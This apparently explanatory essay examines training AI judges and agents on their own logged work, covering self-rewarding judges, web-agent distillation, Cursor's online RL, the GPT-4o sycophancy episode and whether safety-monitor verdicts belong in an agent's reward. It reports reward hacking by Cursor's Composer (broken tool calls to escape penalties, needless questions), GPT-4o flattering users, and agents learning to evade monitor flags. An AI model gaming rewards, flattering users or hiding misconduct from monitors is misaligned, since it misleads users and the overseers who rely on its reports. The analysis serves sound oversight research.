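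But agreement with people on MT-Bench rose by only about one point. GPT-4 scored 79.1 on that benchmark, so there may have been little room to improve. The training may also have mostly taught the judge to notice when an answer addresses a slightly different question, a skill that matters more on some benchmarks than others. The largest gain was on RewardBench's hard chat questions, from 58.9 to 84.2. The reasoning score rose only from 78.5 to 81.0, even though all the training requests were reasoning problems. Accuracy on HelpSteer2's held-out human ratings rose from 65.5 to 71.0, which is better evidence that the judge learned something people care about.

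How the losing answer is made also matters. When the researchers asked a model for a bad answer to the original request, one round of training gave a RewardBench score of 80.7, compared with 83.8 using the altered request. The score was perhaps lower because answers written to be bad are too easy to spot.

The constructed order can also be wrong, for instance when the first answer contains an error and the second happens to suit the original request. The filter is lenient in such cases because the judge gets fifteen attempts. If the judge correctly prefers the second answer nine times out of ten, and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of the fifteen agrees with the wrong order is still 79%. That judgment then enters the training set, along with its argument for the worse answer.

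### A model that scores its own answers

Yuan and colleagues used judging to try to build a better chatbot. They began by fine-tuning Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. To make the judging examples, they had a model write a justification and a score for each answer in a set that people had ranked, then kept those whose scores agreed with the human ranking.

After that, the model produced its own training data. It wrote four answers to each new prompt, gave each answer three scores out of 5, and averaged them. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers became a preference pair. The researchers ran two rounds of this, with 3,964 pairs in the first and 6,942 in the second.

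With GPT-4 as the judge, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 9.9% before it trained on pairs it had made itself, 15.4% after one round and 20.4% after two. Its answers also became more than twice as long, which may explain part of the gain, since model judges tend to favour longer answers. In a blind comparison of answers to 50 prompts, the researchers themselves also preferred the later versions.

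The results for judging are more relevant here. The researchers checked how often the model ranked two answers in the same order as people had. It did so 65.1% of the time without the judging examples and 78.7% with them. Two rounds of self-training raised this to 80.4% and then 81.7%. Human rankings therefore contributed almost fourteen points and self-training three.

The self-made pairs contained only answers, so even those three points didn't come from training on judgments. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the model became a better judge because it became better at following instructions in general. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for training an evaluator on its own verdicts. *Self-Rewarding* is typical in this respect. According to the survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), most self-improvement methods of this kind improve the answers rather than the judge.

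### Judging the judgments

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) tries to fix this by having the model compare its own judgments. The researchers first fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the judging examples from Yuan and colleagues. In each of four rounds, the model wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and judged every answer eleven times. As before, the researchers used the scores to build preference pairs of answers, but they added a rule that favoured the shorter answer when scores were close.

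To train the model's judging, the researchers selected the answer to each prompt that had the most varied scores, reasoning that the judge was least certain about it. The same model, acting as a "meta-judge", compared two judgments of that answer at a time, in both orders, and chose the more accurate one. The researchers used these choices to rank the judgments with a rating system like the one used in chess, then made a preference pair from the top and bottom judgments. They included such pairs only in the first two rounds.

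The model's answers clearly improved. Their win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 22.9% to 39.4% on a benchmark that corrects for length, while plain self-rewarding with the same length rule reached 35.5%. The evidence that the model became a better judge is much weaker. On 170 pairs where GPT-4 had a consistent preference, the model's agreement with GPT-4 rose from 56.0% before training to 57.4% after four rounds, but the standard error on a sample that small is almost four points. Agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the gain didn't last.

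The meta-judge also came to strongly favor higher scores. When two judgments gave different scores, it initially chose the higher one 63% of the time. After one round of training, it did so 98% of the time. The judge's average score rose from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5 in two rounds. The researchers had rules to limit length and position bias, but the meta-judge had no external check on whether a high score was deserved.

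### Filtered and copied judgments

The three methods take different amounts of information from outside the model. Wang and colleagues supplied a known order for every pair in every round. Yuan and colleagues supplied human rankings at the start and used Anthropic's Claude 2 to decide when to stop each training run. Meta-Rewarding started from the same human rankings, then relied on the model's own comparisons. The judge improved most with Wang and colleagues' method, but the benchmarks differ so much that this comparison is only suggestive.

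This is what separates self-training from copying stored verdicts out of a log. Let $j$ be a judgment (the reasons and the verdict), $x$ the material the evaluator reads, and $p_\theta$ the evaluator. If the evaluator writes judgments and then trains on all of them, the average push on its parameters is

$$\mathbb{E}_{j \sim p_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(j \mid x)\right] = 0$$

The pushes cancel out because the evaluator already produces each judgment exactly as often as the training data contains it. Now suppose that training keeps only judgments whose verdict $v(j)$ matches a known answer $v^*$. The average push becomes

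$$\mathbb{E}_{j \sim p_\theta}\left[\mathbf{1}\{v(j)=v^*\}\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(j \mid x)\right] = \nabla_\theta\, P_\theta(v = v^* \mid x)$$

which is the direction that makes the right verdict more likely. The evaluator wrote every word of the training data in both cases. All of the useful signal comes from $v^*$.

In practice, training an evaluator to copy its own verdicts can make it worse. If a developer rounds stored scores to "safe" or "unsafe" before training, a case that the evaluator scored as 55% likely to be unsafe is treated as certainly unsafe. The evaluator then becomes more confident without becoming more accurate. Copying can help when the verdicts come from a better evaluator than the one in training. For example, a fast model can learn from the verdicts of a slow model that reasons at length, but it also learns the slow model's mistakes.

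A log can still support filtered self-training if it contains outcomes. The developer reruns the evaluator on trajectories whose outcomes were established by a test or a later event, and keeps the judgments with correct verdicts. Sun and colleagues did something similar for CODA, but larger models wrote the judgments.

Later work has mostly changed how the judgments are filtered. One training set in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) keeps a pair of judgments only if the answer already marked as better received the higher score. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) addresses the problem for models that read both images and text. Judges for these models have usually learned from human preferences or from large closed models.

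Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and ranked the signals that self-improvement methods use. Formal proof checkers rank first, followed by tests, learned judges and a model's own confidence. They find that the strongest reported gains follow this order, though they call it a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. They also discuss Self-Trained Verification, a recent method that trains the evaluator itself because its errors limit the rest of the system. They consider it an open question whether this escapes the circularity or only moves it elsewhere.

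### What the 2026 theory guarantees

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer a mathematical explanation of why these loops improve models instead of ruining them. They analyse a simplified loop in which the model writes no judgments at all. The reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ in round $t$ is the log-probability that the model $\pi_t$ already assigns to it:

$$r_t(y \mid x) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x)$$

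In each round, the model generates $n$ pairs of answers. Training shifts probability towards the more likely answer in each pair, while a penalty keeps the new model close to the previous one.

The theorem needs a few quantities. Write $y_t^*(x)$ for the answer that the model in round $t$ considers most likely. The starting model's quality is

$$\kappa_0 = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_0(y_0^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

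so a model that always gives its favourite answer a probability of one quarter has $\kappa_0 = 4$, and a less decided model has a larger value. The constant $c$ is the lowest probability that the model gives its favourite answer on any prompt in any round, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the favourite and the runner-up. Both must be above zero. Fu and colleagues also assume that the ideal result of each update is a model the training could actually reach, and that the penalty is weak enough for the sample size. Let $u_T$ be the share of prompts on which the model is still unsure of its favourite answer after $T$ rounds, meaning that it gives that answer a probability of $1-\delta$ or less. Then, with high probability,

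$$u_T \lesssim \frac{1}{\gamma\delta\sqrt{nc}} + \frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\,\left(1+\sqrt{nc}\right)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

where $\lesssim$ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The bound shrinks as $n$ grows. The starting model appears only in the second term, which falls exponentially with the number of rounds. For a single round, Fu and colleagues also prove that on some problems no method of this kind can push the failure rate below roughly $\sqrt{\kappa_0/n}$. A very undecided model with few samples can't fix itself in one step.

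The theorem guarantees that the model becomes confident, whether or not its answer is correct. For example, an evaluator might give "unsafe" a probability of 60% on a trajectory that is in fact safe. With a penalty weight of 1 and perfect optimisation, each round squares the two probabilities and rescales them to add up to one. The probability of the wrong verdict rises from 60% to 69%, then 84%, then 96%, which meets the theorem's standard for success. The paper describes the process as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases, but the mathematics supports that only if the answer the model initially favoured was right.

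Extra rounds also do less than the formula suggests. Because $c$ is defined to cover every round, including the start, $\kappa_0$ can never exceed $1/c$. The second term is therefore never larger than the first, so going from one round to infinitely many can at most halve the bound. Fu and colleagues nevertheless discuss weak starting models as if the second term could dominate. They point to earlier experiments in which gains were large at first and then levelled off. The judge trained by Wang and colleagues did behave that way, but so do many kinds of training. Yuan and colleagues reported win rates that rose by about five points in each of the two rounds, with no levelling off yet.

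Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their worked-out cases are much simpler than real language models. In their setup, the model also generates new data in every round, which they explicitly contrast with learning from a fixed historical log. A developer with an archive of old verdicts therefore can't rely on this theorem to justify training on them.

### What long agent trajectories would require

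None of the 2024 experiments used agent trajectories. To repeat the approach of Wang and colleagues, a developer would need trajectories whose verdicts are known in advance. The developer could run the agent on a slightly altered task, such as cancelling a different booking, and present the result as an attempt at the original task. The developer could also take a successful trajectory and remove a required step, such as the check on the airline's rules. *CASTLE* (2026) is a precedent outside chat. It trains a search system on queries generated from contrasting pairs of listings, so the relevance labels follow from how the queries were built, and it tests the system on labels from a separate source.

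Editing a trajectory is harder than swapping one answer for another. If a later tool result still refers to a step that the developer removed, the evaluator can learn to spot the leftover reference instead of the mistake. The planted mistakes also have to resemble those that agents really make, and some in AgentMonitor's test set are too crude to do so.

The evaluator must already be fairly good, as Wang and colleagues say of their own method. Filtering can only select from judgments the evaluator produces. If the evaluator misses a certain kind of error in all fifteen attempts, the case drops out of the training set and the evaluator doesn't learn to catch that kind of error. A human correction would have supplied the missing judgment. A developer should therefore keep a list of the dropped cases, because they are probably the ones most worth sending to a reviewer.

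The evaluator must also reach correct verdicts for the right reasons, and filtering on yes-or-no verdicts does little to ensure this. If the developer planted the error, the filter can keep only judgments that name the faulty step. In a trajectory of fifty steps, a random guess would pass that check only 2% of the time. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) applies a related idea to mathematics, where earlier self-rewarding methods did poorly, by having the model judge individual steps of a solution.

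In theory, length is less of an obstacle for the evaluator than for the agent, because $\kappa_0$ depends on how much the model writes, and the evaluator reads the whole trajectory but writes only a critique. If the model's most likely next token never has a probability above 0.99, a critique of 150 tokens gives a $\kappa_0$ of at least 4.5, while 10,000 tokens of agent output give at least $10^{43}$. The theory doesn't address whether the evaluator understands what it read.

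Finally, Wang and colleagues tested only comparisons between two answers, and in training the first and second answers won equally often. A monitor usually sees one trajectory at a time, and nearly all of them are harmless. An evaluator trained on equal numbers of good and bad trajectories could flag far too many harmless ones, so the developer would have to reset its threshold on ordinary traffic and check it after every round. If a monitor's scores crept upwards as they did in Meta-Rewarding, a fixed cut-off like AgentMonitor's 68 would let more and more bad actions through.

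## The case for training the agent on its own logged work

An agent keeps making the same mistakes until someone changes it, however good its evaluator becomes, so some developers would use the log to train the agent too. The log shows the tasks people actually requested, the tools and files the agent had, and how the agent fails, which expert demonstrations mostly leave out. Someone demonstrating how to export a spreadsheet doesn't open the wrong menu first, so an agent trained on the demonstration never learns how to get back out of it. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), in which a team at the company Shanghai Qiji Zhifeng describes a family of computer-operating agents, gives this as a reason to keep training on fresh attempts, since an agent working alone can end up in situations that its demonstrations never contained.

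### What happens to failed attempts

Suppose an agent attempts a task eight times and succeeds twice. Filtered fine-tuning trains on the two successes and discards the six failures. As with an evaluator's filtered judgments, this makes accepted outputs more likely, and accepted outputs are successes only if the evaluator is right. The method is simple and stable, but easy tasks dominate the data. Tasks the agent never solves contribute nothing, and a task it solves nine times in ten contributes nine times as many trajectories as one it solves once in ten, unless the developer caps the number per task.

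Preference pairs do use the failures. Two successes and six failures give twelve possible pairs. A common method, direct preference optimisation, minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau^+)}{\pi_0(\tau^+)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau^-)}{\pi_0(\tau^-)}\right)$$

where $\tau^+$ is the successful attempt, $\tau^-$ the failed one, $\pi_\theta$ the agent in training, $\pi_0$ the agent before training, $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ a constant that controls how closely training holds the agent to its starting point. The formula treats each attempt as a whole. If a 50-step attempt went wrong at step 40, training pushes down the 39 sound steps along with the bad one, although some of this cancels out if the successful attempt contains similar steps. A cleaner pair would have two attempts that share everything up to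 the point where they diverge. The NorthCUA software saves the state of the computer at verified milestones, so that the agent can retry the rest of a hard task from there. Its developers use this to collect more successes, but the same saved states could supply pairs of that kind.

RL can learn from failures without pairing them. In group-relative policy optimisation, the method NorthCUA uses, the agent makes a group of attempts at one task, and each attempt $i$ with reward $r_i$ gets a push of

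$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Training makes an attempt with a positive $A_i$ more likely and one with a negative $A_i$ less likely. With a reward of 1 for an accepted attempt and 0 for a rejected one, the formula gives the following for eight attempts.

| What happened | Push on each accepted attempt | Push on each rejected attempt |
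|---|---|---|
| Two successes, both accepted | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Two successes, plus one failure accepted by mistake | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| No successes, one failure accepted by mistake | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| All accepted, or all rejected | 0 | 0 |

A mistaken acceptance does the most damage on a task that the agent can't yet do, because the false success gets the largest push in the table. Those are also the tasks where an evaluator's acceptances are least reliable, as CODA's results on scientific software showed. (Subtracting reward for a monitor's flags is a different matter, since the agent may learn to avoid only the flags.)

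### A web agent trained on accepted trajectories

In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, Lù and Reddy (2026) tested filtered fine-tuning on web tasks. The log came from a stronger agent, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, so this was distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from a large "teacher". The student was Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters.

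The teacher first played the roles of 250 invented people while exploring six self-hosted websites, including a forum, an online shop and a code-hosting site. It then wrote 3,000 tasks, each with a hint about what success would look like. For a task about replying to a forum post, for example, the hint was that the user's comment should appear on the post's page. The teacher then attempted each task without the hint.

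Gemini 3 Pro was also the judge. It read the task, the hint, the agent's actions and reasoning, the text structure of the final page, and the first and last screenshots. Then it answered four questions:

1. Did the agent repeat actions without making progress?
2. Did it perform unnecessary actions with unintended side effects?
3. How close to optimal was its performance, on a four-point scale?
4. Did it complete the task successfully?

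Lù and Reddy put the question about success last so that the judge would consider possible problems before deciding. But only the last answer determined whether a trajectory entered the training set. If the judge noticed a harmful side effect and still called the attempt successful, the student trained on that attempt. A developer who cares about side effects could also filter on the second answer, without any extra judging.

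The judge accepted 2,322 trajectories (about 77% of the total), which averaged seven steps. After fine-tuning on these, the student had a higher success rate on all five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Relation to the training sites | Student before | Student after | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Same sites, new tasks written by people | 31.0 | 41.5 | 51.2 |
| VisualWebArena | Tasks that require images, some on similar sites | 28.5 | 33.9 | 49.0 |
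| WorkArena L1 | Unseen business software | 33.3 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| WorkArena++ L2 | Same business software, longer tasks | 2.2 | 9.7 | 41.6 |
| MiniWoB | Small artificial web pages | 63.2 | 69.0 | 74.7 |

The benchmarks used programmed checks to decide success, so these gains don't depend on the judge's ratings. The 18-point gain on unseen business software is the most impressive, but it is uneven. Of the roughly 60 extra tasks the student completed there, about 35 involved ordering items from a catalogue, which resembles shopping on one of the training sites. Its success rate at filtering lists stayed at 1.7%. The longer tasks included 26 that were impossible by design, and the student handled none of these correctly, while the teacher got half of them right. A training set made only of completed tasks probably contains few examples of an agent stopping when it should.

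Including failed attempts in the training data appears to make the student worse. A student trained on all 2,999 of the teacher's trajectories scored 37.0% on WebArena, while one trained only on the 2,322 that passed the filter scored 41.5%. Another student also scored 37.0% with only 715 accepted trajectories, so adding the 677 rejected attempts cancelled the benefit of more than 1,600 accepted ones. The 4.5-point difference is 17 tasks out of 381 and comes from single training runs, so its exact size is uncertain, but one would expect an agent that imitates failures to score lower.

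Nobody has compared the judge's verdicts with human labels, and here a model was judging its own work. The verdicts also depended heavily on the hints, and 632 of 2,968 changed when Lù and Reddy reran the judge without them. In 144 of those cases, the judge accepted the trajectory with the hint and rejected it without. The paper calls these false positives that the hints helped to catch, but that description better fits the other 488, which the judge rejected with the hint and accepted without it. If the hints were right, a judge without them would have let several hundred failures into the training set.

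Removing the teacher's written reasoning from the training data lowered the student's WebArena score from 41.5% to 33.6%. Truncating each block of reasoning to 500 characters lowered it further, to 31.0%, and truncating to 250 lowered it to 26.8%, below the untrained model's score. A log that shortens long text to save space may therefore be worse for training than one that omits the text.

### An evaluator that opens the file

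Lù and Reddy used a judge that never interacted with the website and had to infer from the record whether the task was complete. NorthCUA's evaluator is itself an agent, and it starts work with the computer as the first agent left it. It can retrieve any step of the log, run read-only commands, take new screenshots and open the applications.

If a task asks for a PDF of a workbook with the overdue invoices highlighted, an export command in the log proves only that the agent tried to create it. Listing the folder shows whether the file exists. The evaluator has to open the PDF and compare it with the workbook to learn whether the right invoices are highlighted. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* requires the evaluator to link each finding to evidence of this kind. The evaluator writes the criteria before scoring the attempt, which makes it harder to adjust the standard to fit the result. The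 software also records the evaluator's actions separately, so that nobody mistakes a change made during inspection for the agent's work.

Besides task completion, the evaluator reports on process quality, efficiency, side effects, the cause of any failure and its own uncertainty. Developers can then set different thresholds for different training sets. For example, they can exclude detours from a set meant to teach concise work, and keep successful attempts that include a mistake and its correction in a set meant to teach recovery. Failed attempts can also be partly useful. If the agent completed three subtasks before the application crashed, a reviewer can extract those steps and their context.

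NorthCUA's developers use this evaluator mainly to help select data for the first stage of training. That stage uses a broad collection of more than four million steps from trajectories judged to have completed their tasks. The second stage uses fewer, longer trajectories that all passed a programmed test, and the final stage, RL, also uses programmed tests to set the reward. This order makes sense because the agent is most likely to learn to exploit errors in the reward during RL. The report describes gains on desktop and web tasks at all three model sizes after the last two stages. Since the evaluator's main role was in the first stage, those gains can't be credited to it alone.

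For RL, the developers chose tasks on which the agent's trial attempts had mixed results. This saves computing time because, under the formula above, the agent learns nothing from a task when all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail. The set of useful tasks therefore changes as the agent improves, and an old log becomes a less useful source of them.

### Which successes to keep

A test that checks only the final result accepts clumsy work along with good work. *Quality, Not Just Outcome* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two attempts at the same programming task that both passed the tests. One took 36 steps, while the other took 73 and included many interrupted and forcibly stopped commands. Filtered fine-tuning would train the agent on both and give the longer one more weight because it has more steps.

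The score is a weighted average of seven parts, each between 0 and 1, that a program can calculate from the log without using a model. The parts that measure focus make up 40% of the weight. They check, for instance, whether the agent works with fewer and fewer files as it approaches a solution. Another 25% is for a simple word-based check of whether the agent's stated intention matches its next action. A further 25% is for the rhythm of the work. One part gives full marks if the first successful edit comes between 20% and 50% of the way through, and another checks whether the agent tries something different after an error. The last 10% penalises obvious faults such as repeating a failing command.

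Li and colleagues took 38,382 successful trajectories that were short enough to train on from a public collection of a large coding agent's logs. They used several methods to select sets of 1,024 trajectories, trained the same 30-billion-parameter model on each set, and tested each trained model on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems.

| Trajectories used for training | Problems solved (%) |
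|---|---|
| None | 24.4 |
| Random successes | 24.8 |
| Shortest successes | 24.2 |
| Highest score | 27.6 |
| Highest score, matched in length to the random set | 27.0 |
| Chosen by GPT-4o as a judge | 28.4 |
| Lowest score | 21.8 |

The random set was selected by outcome alone, and training on it hardly helped. Training on the lowest-scoring successes made the model worse than no training. Of the benchmark's 500 problems, the model trained on the highest-scoring set solved 14 more than the model trained on the random set. With only one training run each, chance could explain that gap. The 29-problem gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring sets is more convincing. Five software-engineering students also compared successful attempts at the same task, and their choices matched the score's ranking in 79% of the pairs where they gave consistent answers.

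The ablations are less reassuring. When Li and colleagues removed the check on intentions and selected trajectories using the rest of the score, the model trained on them solved only 23.0% of the problems, fewer than with random selection. Either most of the score's benefit comes from that check or single training runs vary by several points. The model judge did slightly better than the full score, but Li and colleagues estimate that using it on all 38,382 trajectories would cost about $2,750, while the scoring program needs less than an hour on an ordinary server. A developer could use the program to discard the worst trajectories and pay for a judge only on the rest.

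### When the successes are the agent's own

Lù and Reddy, and Li and colleagues, each trained a small model on a larger model's log. An agent's own successes contain less that is new to it, because it could already produce them. In *EvoIn*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much those successes add. Their agent, built on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, answers questions about long documents by searching them, reading parts of them and running small programs.

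As a control, they had the agent attempt the training tasks under its ordinary instructions, kept 12,035 successful trajectories and fine-tuned it on them. They compared this with a procedure in which Claude Opus 4.7 analyzed the agent's failures and proposed better instructions over ten rounds, separately for each of 23 types of task. The agent then worked under the best instructions, a judge kept only fully correct trajectories, and another model, GLM-5.2, rewrote these to remove references to the special instructions. After training, every version of the agent ran under the ordinary instructions. The table gives the share of answers that were fully correct.

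| Training data | Familiar types of task (%) | Unseen benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | 19.0 |
| Own successes, ordinary instructions | 37.8 | 18.4 |
| Own successes, improved instructions | 45.0 | 19.7 |
| Own successes, improved instructions, rewritten | 46.8 | 28.2 |
| As above, but with Qwen also doing the work of Claude and GLM | 42.0 | 18.9 |

Training on the agent's ordinary successes added less than two points on familiar tasks and nothing on unseen ones. The improved instructions produced most of the gain on familiar tasks, because they led the agent to work in ways it had rarely used before. For example, some told it to check a document's length before deciding whether to read it all or search it. The figures for familiar tasks are probably a little too high, because Dou and colleagues chose the best instructions using the same questions they later tested the agent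 on.

Reusing a log can cause problems if developers have since changed the surrounding software. Without rewriting the log, the trained agent sometimes claimed that its instructions required a step, then called a tool that no longer existed. It ran out of turns on 19.4% of questions from unseen benchmarks, compared with 6.1% after rewriting. When Qwen did every job itself, the improvement on unseen benchmarks disappeared, although that run also had about half as many training examples. So the agent can learn from its own log, but in this experiment much of what it learned came from stronger models that had changed the log first.

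### Learning from live users

A deployed agent's log also contains its users' reactions. According to Daily Dose of Data Science, an online course, the code editor company Cursor argues for using these reactions because a developer can easily simulate a computer but not the person supervising the agent.

Cursor first applied this to Tab, the model that suggests code as a programmer types. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* shows how simple the reward can be, using an open-source editor extension. If the user presses the Tab key, the software records the suggestion as accepted. If the user does something else or ten seconds pass, it records a rejection. Most of these rejections would be worthless as demonstrations, but RL can use them to learn when to make no suggestion. Suppose an accepted suggestion earns $a$, a rejected one costs $b$, and silence earns nothing.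 A suggestion with probability $p$ of acceptance is then worth making only if

$$p > \frac{b}{a+b}$$

Jain reports in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the two figures share a baseline, users accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$) and ignored fewer.

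*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the same approach for Composer, Cursor's coding agent. The company serves a version of the model to users, turns their responses into rewards, trains on them and serves the new version. According to a summary by daily.dev, a news site for programmers, the cycle takes about five hours. In a randomised comparison, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. The improvements are small and reported by the company itself, but they come from real work. The short cycle also avoids a weakness of older logs, which record the behaviour of a predecessor and not of the agent about to be trained.

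The same summary reports that Composer learned two kinds of reward hacking. It produced broken tool calls that let it escape a negative reward, and it asked unnecessary questions instead of making edits. The unnecessary questions have the same cause as the success with Tab. If bad edits are penalized and questions are not, the agent earns more reward by asking whenever it is unsure. Users of a code-completion tool probably welcome fewer suggestions, but a coding agent that keeps asking questions isn't doing its job.

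### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of training on user feedback was OpenAI's 25 April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem published a week later, says that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

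Willison (2025), a software developer whose blog post quotes the post-mortem at length, identifies the main change as a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, including better use of memory and newer data, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial separately. Because the assessment was early, exactly how much the button-based reward contributed is unknown.

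A simple calculation shows how a useful signal can have this effect. Suppose the main reward gives a flattering answer 0.3 points less than an honest one, and the users' ratings give it 0.6 points more. If the ratings have weight $w$ and the main reward $1-w$, flattery pays when

$$0.6\,w > 0.3\,(1-w)$$

or when $w$ is above one third. Below that weight the ratings can improve the model in other ways without making flattery worthwhile. A little above it, RL starts to push towards flattery. (The numbers are invented; OpenAI didn't publish its weights.)

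OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. The user trial was a poor safeguard against this fault because it measured much the same thing as the new reward, which was whether people liked the answers. A model that had learned to please people would therefore pass.

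OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage, then restored the previous version. It also changed its release process so that problems with a model's behaviour can block a launch, as other safety risks do, and promised to announce even subtle updates. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI had promised to change its training techniques and instructions to steer the model away from sycophancy. It did not give up on user feedback, and its post-mortem still calls the thumbs signal "often useful" because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

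People who favour training on logs can reply that the fault here was in the signal, not in reusing logs. A thumbs-up records how someone felt about an answer just after reading it. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's first statement that the update focused too much on short-term feedback. A log can hold better evidence that flattery doesn't change, such as whether the code passed its tests or the booking was actually cancelled.

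This reply is convincing for tasks with a reliable test, but weaker for much of what people ask a deployed agent to do. Advice about a job or a relationship may have no outcome that a log could record. Even for code, Cursor used users' behaviour as its signal and still got an agent that asked questions to avoid being marked down. Developers also have to detect a bad signal before releasing the model, and a trial with OpenAI's users couldn't reveal the problem because they liked the answers.

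## The case for keeping a monitor's verdicts out of the agent's training

OpenAI's user trial missed the sycophancy in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o because the trial and the new reward measured nearly the same thing, whether people liked the answers. A safety monitor could fail in the same way if its verdicts became part of an agent's reward. Some researchers therefore want developers to use logs for analysis, human review and testing, and to keep the monitor's verdicts out of the agent's training altogether.

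Their worry is that a fall in flags would no longer mean much. With recall $r$, false positive rate $f$ and a share $p$ of bad trajectories, a monitor flags this share of everything it reads:

$$rp + f(1-p)$$

Suppose 2% of trajectories contain misconduct, and the monitor catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 0.4% of the rest. It then flags about 2% of all trajectories. The developer starts subtracting reward for each flag, and after some training the monitor flags only 0.6%. Misconduct may have fallen to 0.25% of trajectories, or it may still be at 2%, with the monitor now catching only a tenth of it. Both would give a flag rate of about 0.6%, so the developer needs other evidence to tell which happened.

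If the monitor has had no influence on training, then training has never rewarded the agent for lowering the monitor's recall $r$. Recall can still drop for other reasons, such as new tools or longer tasks, but a fall in flags is much better evidence of improved conduct than it would be if the monitor's verdicts had been used in training.

### Testing a finished model

A developer who keeps verdicts out of the reward can still act on them, for instance by discarding a finished model that the monitor flags too often. MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, argues that this differs from training on the verdicts in kind, not only in strength.

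The post imagines a developer with a list of ideas for training an aligned model, meaning one that behaves as intended. Only one idea in ten works. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned ones fail. But a misaligned model that fails the test needs only a small change to its weights to pass.

If the developer adds a penalty for failing the test to the training objective, MacDermott expects the resulting model to be aligned about 10% of the time, as if there had been no test. Training would mostly make that small change and leave the misalignment in place. The post admits that this is a guess about how training tends to go. The alternative is to train normally, test the finished model, and start again with another idea if it fails. In that case Bayes' rule gives the chance that a model which passes is aligned:

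$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = 50\%$$

MacDermott compares this to two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker and test for one by asking for a translation of a sentence. Alice stops strangers and asks them, and she finds a French speaker. Bob puts up a poster announcing the prize and the sentence, so the first passer-by can look up the translation and collect the money without knowing French.

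Discarding models is expensive, though. Only 18% of models in the example pass, so the developer needs between five and six training runs on average to get one that passes, and half of the models that pass are still misaligned. A second test of the same quality, with independent errors, would raise the aligned share of passing models from 50% to 90%, but only 9% of models would pass both tests. The method hardly helps when few models are aligned and the test is weak. MacDermott concedes that if 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as the others, a model that passes has a 2% chance of being aligned.

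The harm this kind of selection can do is also limited. Picking the best of eight finished runs makes any given kind of model at most eight times as likely as in a single run, which is at most three bits of selection ($\log_2 8 = 3$). If one run in a thousand produces a model whose misconduct the monitor can't detect, the developer ends up with such a model at most 0.8% of the time.

RL applies pressure at every update, and the effects multiply. For illustration, if hidden misconduct starts at odds of one to a million and each update raises those odds by 5%, they reach about one to 60 after 200 updates and 300 to one in favour after 400. The limit on selection is less reassuring when hidden misconduct is common to begin with. In MacDermott's example, 9% of models are misaligned and pass the test, and an eightfold increase would bring that share to 72%.

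One reader replied that ideas for alignment probably succeed or fail together. MacDermott answered that testing still helps whenever some ideas work and others don't. The objection can still be serious. Suppose, as an extreme case, that there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. If the first model passes, the chance that it is aligned is still 50%. But a developer who retrains until a model passes will always get one eventually, and it will be aligned only 10% of the time, no better than with the penalty. So the developer should count the failures and treat a long series of them as a reason to doubt the model that finally passes.

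Another reply called the contrast too simple, because an ordinary training objective already overlaps with whatever the test measures. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a longer response to the post, argues that developers have many imperfect measures of alignment, some better used in training and others better held back for testing. That seems right, and it is compatible with holding back the best monitor. MacDermott also accepts that real developers use the last test's score to choose what to try next, rather than picking ideas at random, so they can gradually overfit to the test. According to the post, this is a much smaller problem in practice than training on the test.

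### What OpenAI does with a flag

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a monitoring system that the company expanded after its agents broke into the AI model host Hugging Face in July. The details here come from NDTV Profit, and nearly all are OpenAI's own claims.

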